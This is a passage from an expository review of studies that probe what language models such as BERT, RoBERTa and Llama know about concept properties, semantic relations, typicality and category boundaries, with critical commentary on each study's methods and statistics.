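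The kind of property also mattered. The larger RoBERTa identified concepts about equally well from functional properties (bears eat fish) and encyclopaedic ones (bears live in forests), but less well from visual ones (bears have fur). A model trained only on text may have learned little about how things look. But visual properties are also poorer clues, because a perceptual property belonged on average to about six concepts in the norms, and any other property to about three. Weir and colleagues didn't separate these explanations by comparing only properties that belong to the same number of concepts.

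The larger RoBERTa scored higher when the prompt listed properties that many people had named than when it listed properties that few had named, regardless of their order. Putting the most commonly named properties first raised the score by up to .2 in the shorter prompts.

This is strong evidence that the models associate concepts with the properties people think of, but weaker evidence of anything more. "Rotors" and "pilot" are both associated with helicopters, and a model could combine such clues without using the words "has" and "is".

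### Fur or teeth

Weir and colleagues also ran the test in reverse. The volunteers had listed properties by completing phrases such as "a bear has", so the researchers gave the models the same phrases and compared their completions with the volunteers'. They put "Everyone knows that" before the phrases to steer the models towards general facts.

| "A bear has": people | Number who named it | Larger RoBERTa | Probability |
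|---|---|---|---|
| fur | 27 | teeth | 36% |
| claws | 15 | claws | 18% |
| teeth | 11 | eyes | 5% |
| cubs | 7 | ears | 3% |
| paws | 7 | horns | 2% |

Apart from "horns", RoBERTa's completions are true, but they are not what people choose to mention. Nearly every animal a person might be asked about has eyes and ears, so listing them would be a poor way to describe a bear. Weir and colleagues borrow an example from earlier work on property norms. People can confirm that a dog is larger than a pencil, but they would hardly ever list this as a property of dogs. When asked for the properties of a thing, the volunteers tended to give the salient ones, which set it apart from other things.

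RoBERTa was given no such request. It estimated which word would follow "Everyone knows that a bear has" in a text, and a word can be probable there because it suits almost any animal. The absence of "fur" from its top five predictions doesn't show that it hasn't linked bears with fur, just as the volunteers' failure to mention eyes doesn't show that they think bears have no eyes.

The log ratio that Kurita and colleagues used for stereotypes might bring the model's list of properties closer to the volunteers' list. Dividing the probability of "teeth" after "a bear has" by its probability after "a ___ has" would lower the scores of properties that suit every animal. Weir and colleagues didn't try this. Even then, only the order of the lists would be comparable, because a volunteer who wrote "fur" could also write "claws", whereas a higher probability for one of the model's completions leaves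 less for the others.

Weir and colleagues scored the completions by mean average precision, counting a completion as correct if people had named that property. The larger RoBERTa scored .50 for "made of", .46 for "is a", .32 for "has", .26 for "has a" and .19 for "is". The larger BERT scored .32 for "is a". Among the correct completions, the models' ranking correlated only weakly with how many people named each property, at most .39 for any model or phrase.

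The "is a" prompts come closest to testing categories, and they show the same gap between what is salient and what is probable. People described a bucket as a container, a vessel or a cylinder. The larger RoBERTa's completions were "toilet", "bucket", "tool" and "container". Some of the other models' top completions had little to do with the subject. Both sizes of BERT completed nearly every "made of" prompt with "wood".

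Removing the opening phrase "Everyone knows that" also made a big difference. The larger RoBERTa lost nearly .3 on the "has" prompts, almost its whole score, while on the "is a" prompts the models did slightly better on average. The word "has" can introduce a verb, as in "has arrived", and even with the opening phrase, the larger BERT's completions for a motorcycle began with "crashed", "arrived" and "died". Differences in score between prompts may therefore reflect their wording as much as what the models have learned.

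### Finishing other people's sentences

If people and models match poorly on property lists because the tasks differ, they should agree better when both finish a sentence. In *The Generative Nature of Commonsense Knowledge*, a psychology thesis at Emory University, Ellison (2020) tested this with the larger RoBERTa and 2,843 sentences, each of which at least 100 people had completed. The sentences vary in how much they restrict the answer. For "The old house will be torn ___", 93% of people wrote "down", while for "Helen reached up to dust the ___", the most common answer was "shelf", with 37%.

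RoBERTa's top completion matched the most common human answer for 45.4% of the sentences. Individual people gave that answer 48.6% of the time on average, so RoBERTa was nearly as good as a typical participant at matching it. RoBERTa also tended to give the most common answer a higher probability when more people agreed on it (r = .60). Differences in human agreement account for about 36% of the variation in RoBERTa's probabilities.

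This result seems sound, but Ellison's explanation is less convincing. Ellison argues that simple features such as word frequency and sentence length can't be responsible, because they explained only about 6% of the variation in RoBERTa's raw scores. But raw scores from different sentences aren't comparable. Adding the same amount to every word's score in a sentence leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, so a word can have a high raw score even where the model gives it a very low probability.

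Raw scores can be compared within a single sentence, because the difference between two words' scores is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. Ellison's second experiment made this comparison in 34 of Federmeier and Kutas's contexts, the source of the lipstick example. The average scores were 46.18 for the expected word, 42.74 for a word from the same category and 41.29 for a word from another category. By these averages, the expected word was about 31 times as probable as the word from the same category (e^3.44), which was about four times as probable as the word from another category (e^1.45).

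These figures give another reason to doubt the larger RoBERTa's score of 29.4% in Lialin and colleagues' version of this test. A model that prefers the expected word by a factor of 31 on average is unlikely to get most of the comparisons wrong.

The three averages fall in the same order as people's N400 responses, which Ellison takes as a sign that RoBERTa's knowledge is organized into categories. But lipstick is also more similar to mascara than to an earring, both in its use and in the sentences where it appears, so a model that had learned only degrees of similarity would produce the same order. Ellison concedes this and notes that the experiment didn't test for category boundaries.

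### Six relations and 48 people

Finding out whether a model treats is-a differently from part-of requires testing more than one relation. Cao and colleagues tested six, asking for hypernyms, hyponyms, wholes, parts, opposites and synonyms. They combined 40 prompts with suitable nouns to make 10,507 items, 4,809 of them for hypernyms. They gave the same items to 48 people and six models: two sizes each of BERT and RoBERTa, and the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3, which predict text from left to right.

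Four people answered each item, each giving up to five one-word nouns. Cao and colleagues pooled the answers to each item and ranked the words by how often they occurred. The human scores are therefore those of a small panel, and a single person would probably score somewhat lower.

| | People | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| First answer correct, opposites | 90% | 57% |
| First answer correct, other relations | 54% to 75% | Typically about 30% |
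| Correct words found, relations other than opposites | 38% to 50% | Below 25% |
| Symmetry, opposites | 88% | 67% |
| Symmetry, synonyms | 65% | 34% |

The first two rows give soundness and the third gives completeness, both measured against sets of correct words. Symmetry applies to relations that hold in both directions, such as the one between the synonyms "reply" and "answer". A model scores on such a pair only if each word is among its top five completions for the other. It also scores zero when it produces neither word, so a low symmetry score doesn't necessarily mean that the model treats the relation as one-way. Counting how often the model gets the second direction right, using only pairs where it got the first right, would separate the two cases.

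For 22.3% of the items, none of the larger BERT's top completions was related to the subject in any of the six ways, according to the answer key. That was the lowest figure among the models, but the figure for people was 3.8%. Part of the gap comes from the instructions. Cao and colleagues told people to answer with nouns and to ignore whether the prompt had "a" or "an", while the models had only the prompt. For "an answer is similar to a ___", one version of Llama had "in" among its top three completions and the other had "but".

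The averages also don't show how much the models depend on wording. With its best prompt, which used "is a type of", the larger RoBERTa gave a correct hypernym as its first answer 47% of the time. That is much closer to people's average of 66% for the five relations other than opposites.

### When people are marked wrong

People got more than a quarter of their first answers wrong on most relations, even though the words were familiar. This is partly due to the answer key. Cao, Yamada and colleagues (2024), in *Misalignment of Semantic Relation Knowledge between WordNet and Human Intuition*, compared 48 people's answers with WordNet and found that more than 60% of the word pairs had no direct link in it. Fewer than 10% of the hypernym answers matched a direct hypernym link, but a correct answer can lack a direct link. For example, "bird" is a correct answer for "robin", but WordNet places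 "thrush" between them.

WordNet also lists some pairs under a different relation from the one people have in mind. People give "night" as the opposite of "day", but WordNet lists it as a part of a day, because "day" can also mean 24 hours. Some of the pairs that people agreed on most, including hypernym pairs, had no matching link in WordNet.

Cao and colleagues used a more generous answer key for the comparison with models. It combined pairs from HyperLex and the category norms with WordNet hypernyms up to two links above the word. The key still leaves out many true answers. "Animal" is more than two links above "robin", so it would count as wrong unless HyperLex or the category norms included the pair.

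Although people and models are scored with the same key, its omissions probably lower people's scores more. When Cao and colleagues looked at the words missing from the key, they found that models seldom produced the same ones as people. On average, a model shared at most about 0.5 of these words per item with people. One exception was "university" for "professor", which people and all the models gave for six of the seven prompts. Adding people's missing answers to the key would therefore raise the human scores more than the models' and widen the gap between them.

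### Masked models against Llama

The smaller Llama has more than 20 times as many parameters as the larger RoBERTa, and the larger Llama has nearly 200 times as many. Even so, the Llama models didn't outperform the masked models on every relation. The table compares the best Llama with the best masked model on each.

| Word to supply | First answer correct | Correct words found |
|---|---|---|
| Hypernym | Llama ahead by 7 points | No significant difference |
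| Hyponym | Masked model ahead by 10 | Masked model ahead by 7 |
| Whole | Llama ahead by 6 | Llama ahead by 3 |
| Part | Masked model ahead by 12 | Masked model ahead by 10 |
| Opposite | Llama ahead by 8 | Llama ahead by 7 |
| Synonym | Llama ahead by 13 | Llama ahead by 6 |

The larger RoBERTa gave the most accurate first answers for hyponyms and parts, with about 25% correct. The paper's abstract says masked models do significantly better in general, but these results don't support that. The lead on hypernyms also depends on averaging over prompts. With each model's best prompt, the larger RoBERTa scored 47% and the larger Llama 46%.

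Llama did well at going from "robin" to "bird" or from "wall" to "building", and worse at the reverse. Cao and colleagues compare this with the "reversal curse", the finding that left-to-right models trained on statements of the form "A is B" often can't complete "B is A". This is a reasonable guess, and a masked model might be less affected because it is trained to fill gaps on either side of a word. But the prompts for the two directions also differ. The hyponym prompts include "a bird, such as a ___" and sentences about words having a more general meaning, while the hypernym prompts include "a robin is a kind of ___". A test that varied only the direction would need prompts that work equally well both ways.

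Cao and colleagues left out the full stop after the gap, to be fair to both kinds of model, and report no test that included it. In Lialin and colleagues' tests, the same omission ruined BERT's score on the lipstick set. The effect can't have been that severe in Cao and colleagues' tests, or the larger RoBERTa would not have reached 47% on hypernyms. But BERT and RoBERTa would probably have scored higher with ordinary punctuation, so the results in which they lost to Llama are less certain than those in which they won.

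The open ending may also have hurt Llama's results, since an adjective is often a sensible next word. That can't fully explain why it did poorly on parts, though, because "a robin is a kind of ___" is just as open and Llama did comparatively well on it.

Larger versions of the masked models did better than smaller ones. On average, the larger RoBERTa's first answer was correct about 9 percentage points more often than the smaller one's. The gain for Llama was 1 point, although the difference in size was far greater, and the larger Llama did worse than the smaller one on opposites.

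### Telling one relation from another

Association alone is less likely to produce a good distinguishability score than to produce a correct first answer, because distinguishability compares only words that are related to the subject. Six relations give 30 comparisons because each pair of relations is tested twice. For example, wholes are compared with parts once when the prompt asks for a whole and once when it asks for a part.

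Cao and colleagues combine the 30 scores by counting how many exceed a threshold p and averaging that count over all thresholds from 0 to 1. People got 21.3, and the models ranged from 7.5 for the smaller BERT to 12.3 for the larger Llama. Cao and colleagues describe these as the number of pairs each can tell apart on average. The figure has a simpler meaning. A pair with a score of .7 counts at every threshold below .7 and at none above it, so

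∫₀¹ (number of pairs with D > p) dp = Σ D(r, s)

The total is the sum of the 30 scores, so people's average score was about .71, and the models' averages ranged from .25 to .41. People separated all 30 pairs to some degree, with every score above .5. Their total of 21.3 therefore does not mean that they confused the other 8.7 pairs.

To see what association alone could achieve, imagine a model that ignores the relation in the prompt. For "day", it always ranks "night" first, then "week", then "hour". When the prompt asks for a whole, "week" comes above "hour" and the model seems to distinguish wholes from parts. When the prompt asks for a part, "week" still comes above "hour", and the score is zero. Such a model could get a positive score in only one direction for each pair of relations, which makes 15 comparisons out of 30. Its total could not exceed 9, and it would get that high only if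 three kinds of word were always at the very top of the list and the other three at the very bottom. (The calculation assumes that the same subjects appear in the tests of every relation, which is only partly true of these data.)

By this standard, people clearly use the relation. The larger RoBERTa has a total of about 9.8 and both versions of Llama have about 12, which is more than association could explain. The other masked models have totals between 7.5 and about 8.7. They could reach these totals without using the relation, but only with an unlikely ordering of the words, so they probably use it a little.

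The masked models' errors look like those of the imaginary model. When prompted for an opposite, the masked models ranked opposites above other related words. But when prompted for any other relation, opposites were the words they were worst at excluding. For "an answer is similar to a ___", people gave "response", "reply" and "solution", while all four masked models ranked "question" first. Getting opposites right is weak evidence that a model knows the relation if it also produces them when prompted for synonyms. Cao and colleagues suggest that the cause is phrases such as "day or night", in which opposites often appear together, but they haven't tested this.

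The Llama models had less of this problem. They had the most difficulty separating hyponyms from hypernyms and synonyms. People had the most difficulty separating synonyms from hypernyms and hyponyms, which fits how Chaffin and Clark's participants sorted word pairs in 1984.

Confusion between relations does not fully explain the models' low totals. The score depends only on the top of each list, down to a cutoff set by the number of correct answers. A model that fills those places with punctuation or unrelated words scores near zero even if it has not confused the relations. The missing full stop could therefore have lowered the masked models' distinguishability as well as their accuracy. Ranking only the words that the key connects with each subject would remove that problem and show more directly whether "is a kind of" and "is a part of" lead a model to different words.

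## Typical members, borderline members and category boundaries

Most of the tests described so far treat "bird" as equally correct for a robin and a penguin, although Rosch's raters in 1975 thought the robin was a much better example. The 209 raters, all English speakers, scored each listed word from 1 (best example) to 7 (worst). They also rated chairs and sofas as better examples of furniture than clocks and vases. In other experiments, people took longer to confirm that an unusual bird is a bird than to confirm that a robin is.

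A low typicality rating can mean that an item is an unusual member of a category or that it may not belong at all. A penguin is an unusual bird but certainly a bird, while a vase may not be furniture. Rosch's ratings don't separate these cases, and one of Rosch's earlier lists of birds included the bat. In 1978 Michael McCloskey and Sam Glucksberg collected separate ratings of how typical an item was and how certain people were that it belonged. They found that certainty also comes in degrees, so some categories have no sharp boundary. A model's completions could therefore match people's typicality ratings without showing where a category ends.

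### Predicting the category or the member

A researcher can look for typicality in completions by keeping the category in the gap and changing the member. If the model has picked up typicality, "bird" should be more probable after "A robin is a" than after "A penguin is a". The alternative is to put the gap where the member goes, as in "A ___ is a bird", and check whether "robin" ranks above "penguin". (The prototypicality score that Cao and colleagues use is a relative of this.)

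Word frequency has a strong effect when the member is in the gap. The rules of probability link the two approaches:

P(robin | bird) = P(bird | robin) · P(robin) / P(bird)

By Bayes' rule, a name's probability in "A ___ is a bird" is P(bird | name) × P(name) / P(bird). P(bird) is the same for every member, so the ranking depends on how strongly each name suggests "bird" and on how common the name is. Suppose "bird" has a probability of .40 after "A kestrel is a" and .20 after "A duck is a", but writers use "duck" ten times as often. "Duck" will then be five times as probable as "kestrel" in "A ___ is a bird", although "kestrel" is the better cue. Dividing by each name's probability in a neutral prompt would remove the effect of how common the name is. The equation holds exactly only for a model whose predictions at different gaps are consistent with each other, and BERT's need not be. Rare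 names can also score lower because the tokenizer splits them, and each extra piece multiplies the score by another number below 1.

Masking the category word removes most of the effect of word frequency, because the model predicts the same word each time. But if "gannet" is rare in the training data, a low probability for "bird" may reflect how little the model has learned about gannets rather than low typicality. The frequency of the category word also matters if a researcher compares "bird" with "furniture".

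### Correlations with people's ratings

In *Do language models learn typicality judgments from text?*, Misra, Ettinger and Rayz (2021) used 565 of Rosch's items to make sentences like "A robin is a bird". They recorded the log probability of the category word, here "bird", in models from the BERT, RoBERTa and GPT families, among others. They compared the results with Rosch's typicality ratings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and around 0 when they are unrelated. The correlations ranged from .24 to .41, and larger models generally matched people's ratings better.

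They also trained a 5-gram model, which predicts a word from the four before it using counts of word sequences. "A robin is a" is four words long, so this model can do well only if it has stored the right phrases. Its correlation was the lowest, but it came close to several of the smaller neural networks, including a compressed RoBERTa. Much of the agreement with people could therefore come from phrases that are common in the text.

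Misra and colleagues pooled all ten categories, which mixes typicality with differences between the category words. Roberts, Moore and colleagues (2023), in *Using Artificial Populations to Study Psychological Phenomena in Neural Models*, repeated the experiment within each category. They also made 50 variants of each model by randomly switching off about a tenth of the network, because a single model may be unusual. Masked models had markedly higher correlations than left-to-right models. The variants as a group had lower correlations than the original models, so the earlier figures are probably somewhat too high.

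Roberts and colleagues also checked for an effect of frequency. They found no correlation between Rosch's ratings and how often the items occur in BERT's training text, and only a slight one (−.08) between those counts and BERT's probabilities. This is good evidence that the result isn't due to some names being more common than others. However, typicality showed up most clearly in categories whose members occur more than 60,000 times on average, where it explained up to about 20% of the variation in probability.

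Misra and colleagues concluded that text alone is not enough to learn typicality. Renner, Denis and colleagues suspected that this result was partly due to the method. In *Exploring Category Structure with Contextual Language Models and Lexical Semantic Networks* (2023), they tried several methods on the smaller BERT, using Rosch's ratings and ratings that Morrow and Duffy collected from 54 people in Britain in 2005. The table gives the average correlation within categories.

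| Method | Britain, younger adults | Britain, older adults | Rosch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency of the member's name | .323 | .296 | .059 |
| Probability of the member: "A ___ is a bird" | .396 | .393 | .303 |
| Probability of the category: "A robin is a ___" | .338 | .280 | .396 |
| Similarity of BERT's vectors, with word senses separated | .473 | .451 | .386 |
| WordNet with frequency counts | .467 | .456 | .448 |
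| BERT's vectors and WordNet combined | .547 | .531 | .528 |

Predicting the member works better for the British ratings, and predicting the category works better for Rosch's. Word frequency is a likely reason. When the model predicts the member, the score partly reflects how frequent the member's name is. This helps with the British ratings, which frequency predicts moderately well, but only adds noise for Rosch's, which are almost unrelated to frequency. Renner and colleagues point instead to the raters' task, since the British raters scored pairs of words and Rosch's scored sentences. Both explanations could be right, because the task may have affected how much the raters favored familiar words. The two methods also handle split words differently, so the comparison doesn't cleanly test either explanation.

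The two sets of ratings correlate at only .57 to .66 where they cover the same items, so a correlation of 1 is not a realistic target for any of these methods. By that standard, .40 is modest but not negligible.

WordNet does as well as BERT here, although nobody built it to record typicality. The score in the table compares a member m with a category c:

similarity = 2 · IC(a) / (IC(c) + IC(m))

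IC is information content, which is high for concepts that rarely appear in text, and a is the most specific WordNet concept that covers both m and c. If WordNet lists the member under the category, then a is c, and scores within the category vary only with how often the member appears in text. But the frequency of names scores only .059 on Rosch's ratings. Some of the difference may come from counting concepts instead of words, so that "orange" the color doesn't count towards the fruit. The rest probably comes from items that WordNet places outside the category, which get lower scores. If so, Rosch's raters were partly grading whether an item belonged to the category.

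*How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* (2025) compares pairs of members instead of whole rankings. It tests Italian categories with sentences of the form "X is a type of Y", using the members that people name most and least readily. The best model, Llama 3.1 70B, did almost 20% better on pairs where people's preference was strong than on pairs where it was weak. However, the score covers the whole sentence, so the frequency of the member's name affects it.

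### From one bird to all birds

People are more willing to extend a new fact to a whole category if they learn it about a typical member. Misra and colleagues tested models for this effect using made-up words, so that the answers could not have appeared in any model's training data. For 12,180 pairs of sentences, they measured the log probability of a conclusion such as "All birds can dax" after a premise such as "Robins can dax".

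Models often repeat phrases, so a premise containing "can dax" makes that phrase more probable in the conclusion, whatever the conclusion is about. Misra and colleagues measured this tendency by substituting a category that didn't fit, such as fruits. They also shuffled the words of the premise to see how much the individual words contributed. These two controls explained 43% of the variation in the scores. After they subtracted the effects of these controls, the scores still correlated with Rosch's ratings, at .27 to .45. Left-to-right models did slightly better than masked models of similar size.

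This result would be evidence of systematic knowledge if the model were inferring from robins to birds, but it could also come from word association, because the score includes the probability of the word "birds". A model that associates "birds" more strongly with "robins" than with "penguins" will score higher after the robin premise even if it infers nothing about daxing. The shuffled premises should have controlled for this, since they still contain "robins", but their weight in the correction was only −.04, against .68 for the mismatched categories. A better test would leave "birds" visible and score only the word "dax".

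### "All", "most" and "some"

In *ALL Dolphins Are Intelligent and SOME Are Friendly*, Apidianaki and Garí Soler (2021) tested whether BERT distinguishes properties that all members of a category share from properties with exceptions. They used sentences with the quantifier missing, such as "___ bananas are healthy". Three people had judged how widely each property applied. In 788 sentences the adjective applied to all or most of the things named, and in 808 it applied to fewer.

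When "all" and "some" were both among the smaller BERT's top ten completions, it ranked "all" higher in 56% of the sentences where "all" was appropriate. Where "some" was appropriate, it ranked "some" higher in only 34%, so it seems to have favored "all" at least as often when "all" was wrong. The rankings largely followed how common the words are. "The" was the top completion for 85.7% of the widely applicable properties, with an average probability of .63, which left little probability for any quantifier. The raw completions give no evidence that BERT separates universal properties from occasional ones, though correcting for each word's general probability might reveal a difference.

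Apidianaki and Garí Soler also masked the adjectives, using 509 nouns whose properties people had listed. With the best prompt, "most balloons are ___", the larger BERT's top ten completions included a listed property for 56.4% of the nouns. Some of the prompts with singular nouns did worse than a simple count of which words most often come before the noun in web text. Apidianaki and Garí Soler attribute BERT's difficulty largely to reporting bias, people's tendency not to state the obvious. Because of this bias, even a model that learned perfectly from its text could miss typical properties. Some of the errors also come from the lists used for scoring. For mittens, BERT proposed colors and shapes, but the list had only "knitted" and "colourful".

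### Where does the list of birds end?

A ranking of completions for "A ___ is a bird" has no built-in boundary between birds and non-birds, so a researcher has to add a rule to find one. The softmax gives every token some probability. The list therefore runs from likely words to absurd ones, and "bat" may rank above a rare bird.

The following probabilities are invented to show how such rules work:

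| Prompt | Completion | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A tomato is a ___ | vegetable | .12 |
| | fruit | .04 |
| A penguin is a ___ | bird | .10 |
| | fish | .06 |
| A whale is a ___ | fish | .15 |
| | mammal | .05 |

The simplest rule is to accept a completion if its probability is above a threshold. A threshold of .08 classifies the penguin as a bird, but the whale as a fish and not a mammal. Lowering the threshold to .05 adds "mammal" for the whale, but also "fish" for the penguin. No single threshold accepts every true completion in the table and rejects every false one, because words like "mammal" are less common than words like "fish".

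A separate threshold for each category would help. If "A trout is a ___" gives "fish" a probability of .60, a threshold of .30 keeps the trout and excludes the whale. But the researcher has to set each threshold using animals whose category is already known, so the boundary comes partly from the researcher. If the researcher sets the threshold for birds using robins and sparrows, it may exclude penguins, and a threshold low enough to include penguins may also include bats. Penguins score low because they are atypical birds and bats because they aren't birds, but the researcher can't distinguish these reasons from the probability alone.

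Instead of setting a threshold, the researcher can compare the category with a rival. This correctly classifies the penguin as a bird, but it classifies the whale as a fish. Correcting for how common the words are could fix the error with the whale. If "fish" has a probability of .002 in the neutral prompt and "mammal" .0004, and "whale" makes "fish" 75 times as likely and "mammal" 125 times, the correction puts "mammal" ahead. But the same correction put "fish" ahead of "bird" in the earlier penguin example. The comparison also forces a choice between categories that may both apply. A tomato is a fruit to a botanist and a vegetable to a cook, and in 1893 the US Supreme Court ruled that it was a vegetable for import tariffs. If "vegetable" scores higher than "fruit", that doesn't show that the model has excluded tomatoes from fruit.

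Yes-or-no questions allow a tomato to count as both a fruit and a vegetable. The researcher gives the model "Is a tomato a fruit? ___", compares the probabilities of "yes" and "no", and then does the same for "vegetable". The point where "yes" and "no" are equally likely may not be the category boundary, because a model may favor "yes" for almost any question. The researcher therefore still needs clear cases, such as trout and hammers for the category "fish", to find out where the boundary should be. Comparing "A whale is a fish" with "A whale is not a fish" is even less reliable, because BERT handles "not" badly. Writers have good reason to point out that whales are not fish, and a model that mostly ignores "not" could learn from those sentences to complete "A whale is a ___" with "fish".

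McCloskey and Glucksberg's data are a better standard than a yes-or-no answer key because they include both typicality and certainty of membership. Researchers could pick items for which the two differ, such as penguins, which people would probably rate as atypical birds but certain members of the category. If a model's score for "bird" falls for penguins as well as for bats, the score reflects typicality. If it falls only for bats, it is closer to marking the category boundary.

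### Boundaries in the vectors

Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, combined these ratings with Rosch's, for a total of 1,049 items in 34 categories. They studied embeddings, the vectors that more than 40 models compute for each item, rather than completions. They used an algorithm to sort these vectors into as many groups as there were human categories. They then scored the groups by adjusted mutual information, which is 1 if the groups match the human categories perfectly and about 0 if they match no better than chance.

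The larger BERT scored .60 at its best layer, matching or outperforming models a hundred times its size. The average for all models, each at its best layer, was about .55. Shani and colleagues conclude that models capture human category boundaries, and that models like BERT, which read text in both directions, do this especially well for their size.

"Boundaries" is too strong a word for what was tested here. Every item came from one of the category lists, so the algorithm never had to reject a non-member. The number of groups was also fixed in advance, and each item had to go in exactly one, so the algorithm couldn't treat a tomato as both a fruit and a vegetable. Many of the categories, such as birds and furniture, are very different from each other. A score of .60 shows that BERT's vectors separate such categories fairly well, but it provides little evidence about borderline cases.

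The vectors matched typicality less well. Shani and colleagues measured how similar each item's vector was to the vector for its category name, using the vectors that enter the first layer, and compared this with people's ratings:

| | Rosch 1973 | Rosch 1975 | McCloskey and Glucksberg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger BERT | .378 | .275 | .250 |
| Larger RoBERTa | .005 | .038 | −.029 |
| Word2Vec | .442 | .349 | .437 |

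Word2Vec, a 2013 method that gives each word a single fixed vector, did better than BERT on all three sets. BERT's highest correlation comes from only 48 items, so it is also the least certain. At the layer that grouped items best, BERT's correlations fell to between −.12 and .15, so a layer can evidently separate categories well without capturing how typical their members are.

RoBERTa's results show why input vectors and completions shouldn't be treated as interchangeable. Its input vectors have almost no relation to Rosch's 1975 ratings, but Misra and colleagues found correlations of at least .24 for the completions of every model they tested, including RoBERTa. The later layers may add information that the input vectors lack. RoBERTa's tokenizer also splits these items into 2.3 pieces on average, compared with 1.65 for BERT. Averaging the pieces may blur the items' meanings, although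 Shani and colleagues found no link between the number of tokens and their results.

### "Who" or "which"

For tomatoes and whales, a researcher can say which definition a completion fits. But some category boundaries are morally or socially disputed and can't be settled by a definition. One is the boundary between people and things, which English marks with pronouns. Writers normally use "who" for people and "which" for things, but they use both for animals.

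In *Speciesist Language and Nonhuman Animal Bias in English Masked Language Models*, Takeshita, Rzepka and Araki (2022) studied how four masked language models treat 46 animal names. They consider it speciesist, meaning unjustly biased against other species, to refer to animals as objects. They compared completions for prompts like "She is a pig who is ___" and "This is a pig which is ___" to find the words whose probability changed most.

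For chickens and pigs, the words that gained most from the object wording included "slaughtered" in BERT and "dried" and "harvested" in RoBERTa. The human wording, which used "she" or "he" and "who", favored words like "clumsy", "sarcastic" and "romantic". BERT and RoBERTa showed similar changes for most of the farm animals, which suggests that the models treat these animals as a group. But these words aren't necessarily the top completions, and the prompts differ in more than respect for the animal. "She is a pig who is ___" suggests an insult or a children's story, so a word describing personality is a sensible guess. Takeshita and colleagues expected the object wording to bring out more negative words, but the human wording did so in three of the four models.

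Takeshita and colleagues' second test used real sentences from books. They masked the pronoun after an animal's name and counted how often the model favored "that" or "which" where the book had "who", "whose" or "whom", and the reverse. All four models leaned towards "that" or "which" for chickens and turkeys, and towards "who" for humans. Contrary to expectation, BERT and RoBERTa also leaned towards "that" or "which" for dogs and cats. They leaned towards "who" for "persian" and "newfoundland", which Takeshita and colleagues explain by noting that these are names of specific breeds. A simpler explanation, at least for "persian", is that the word often refers to a person.

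The more often writers used "that" or "which" for an animal in the models' training text from Wikipedia and a collection of books, the more the models leaned the same way, with correlations of .55 for RoBERTa and .74 to .81 for the others. RoBERTa's lower figure makes sense because it also trained on text that the counts leave out. The counts probably exaggerate how often writers treat animals as objects, since "that" can refer to people too. *Speciesism in everyday language* (Leach, 2022) separately examined the language itself and found that words for concern and value were more closely associated with humans than with many other animals, and more closely with companion animals than with most others.

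When BERT gives "which" a higher probability than "who" for a chicken, that is reasonable evidence of how people write about chickens, but not of how they ought to. Takeshita and colleagues argue for their standard on ethical grounds, and someone who rejects those grounds could accept all their measurements and see no error in the completions. The pattern also appears in other language models. *Speciesism in Natural Language Processing Research* (2024) reports that GPT models did not reject speciesist practices unless a prompt encouraged them to, and that they improved only partly even then.

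### Names, places and jobs

Google PAIR's *What Have Language Models Learned?*, an interactive essay from 2021, lets readers compare the larger BERT's completions for pairs of sentences that differ in one detail. BERT predicts that people in one US state buy things like cattle and horses, and that people in New York buy things like clothes, books and art. It predicts earlier birth years for people named Elsie than for people named Lauren, and more typically masculine jobs for Jim than for Jane. Some of these associations are accurate. People named Elsie, for example, do tend to be older.

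But the top birth years also include 1800, 1900 and 2000. Books and Wikipedia mention round-numbered years more often, though people aren't more likely to be born in them. The completions therefore reflect both facts about people and writing habits. The probabilities alone don't show which is which, so checking requires outside data such as birth records.

Google PAIR added a year to a prompt about jobs and compared BERT's probabilities for "he" and "she" from 1908 to 2018. The gap shrank by about the same amount for every job, whereas the real changes were uneven, and accounting went from mostly male to mostly female. BERT had picked up the general trend without the history of particular occupations.

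The essay also describes Zari, a version of BERT with extra training on sentences in which gendered nouns had been swapped, such as "lady" for "gentleman". Zari gave "he" and "she" equal probabilities for both doctors and nurses. The extra sentences didn't swap people's names, though, and the link between masculine names and doctors weakened only slightly.

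## Tests of whether the answers are consistent

If BERT completes "A car is a ___" with "vehicle" because it has learned what cars are, it should also choose "vehicles" after "Cars are", since both sentences state the same fact. Researchers have also reworded prompts, and invented new animals to test which properties a model assigns to them. A model that has only stored certain phrases should do worse on these tests than on the original prompts.

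Inconsistent answers are evidence against general knowledge if both prompts are natural and have the same right answer. Consistent answers are weaker evidence for it, because a program that answers "bird" every time is also consistent, and a strong association between "car" and "vehicle" could produce the same answer for most rewordings.

### "Cars are trees"

Ravichander and colleagues expanded Ettinger's 18 affirmative sentences to 576, using WordNet to find more members of the same nine categories: birds, insects, fish, vehicles, tools, buildings, trees, flowers and vegetables. They chose only nouns with a single sense in WordNet, so ambiguous words like "bat" shouldn't explain the errors. BERT's top completion from its whole vocabulary was the expected category for 23.1% of the sentences, and the category was in its top five for 49.0%. On Ettinger's 18 sentences, the figures were 38.9%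 and 100%.

They then ranked only the nine category names, first with singular prompts and then with plural ones such as "Robins are ___". The table shows how often the right category came first.

| | Singular | Plural | Right in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 67.5% | 44.1% | 36.6% |
| BERT without "is a" or "are" | 30.6% | 39.8% | 20.7% |
| Word2Vec | 60.6% | 54.7% | 43.8% |
| Always the largest category | 22.9% | 22.9% | 22.9% |

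For "cars are", BERT ranked "trees" first and "vehicles" second. For "robins are", it ranked "flowers" above "birds".

The most important comparison is with Word2Vec, which reads no sentence here. It picks the category word whose vector is closest to the vector for "robin", so its singular score of 60.6% shows how well association alone can do. BERT's 67.5% is only 40 more correct items out of 576. With plurals, Word2Vec is ahead by 11 points. It also gets more items right in both forms, which makes it more consistent than BERT on this test even without a sentence. BERT's singular score is therefore weak evidence of anything beyond association, and a good consistency score wouldn't have been strong evidence either.

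BERT uses the words "is a". Its score on the singular prompt falls by more than half without them, although "robin ___" is such an odd prompt that the lower score probably understates how well BERT could do from associations alone. Adding "are" to the plural prompt raises the score by only 4 points.

BERT's singular and plural answers are loosely connected. It got 30.9% of the items right only in the singular, 7.4% only in the plural and 25% in neither. So it got the plural right for 54% of the items it got right in the singular, and for 23% of those it got wrong in the singular.

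### Does the plural prompt test grammar?

"Robins are ___" naturally continues with an adjective such as "common", whereas "A robin is a ___." needs a noun. BERT's worse score with plurals could therefore be due to the grammar.

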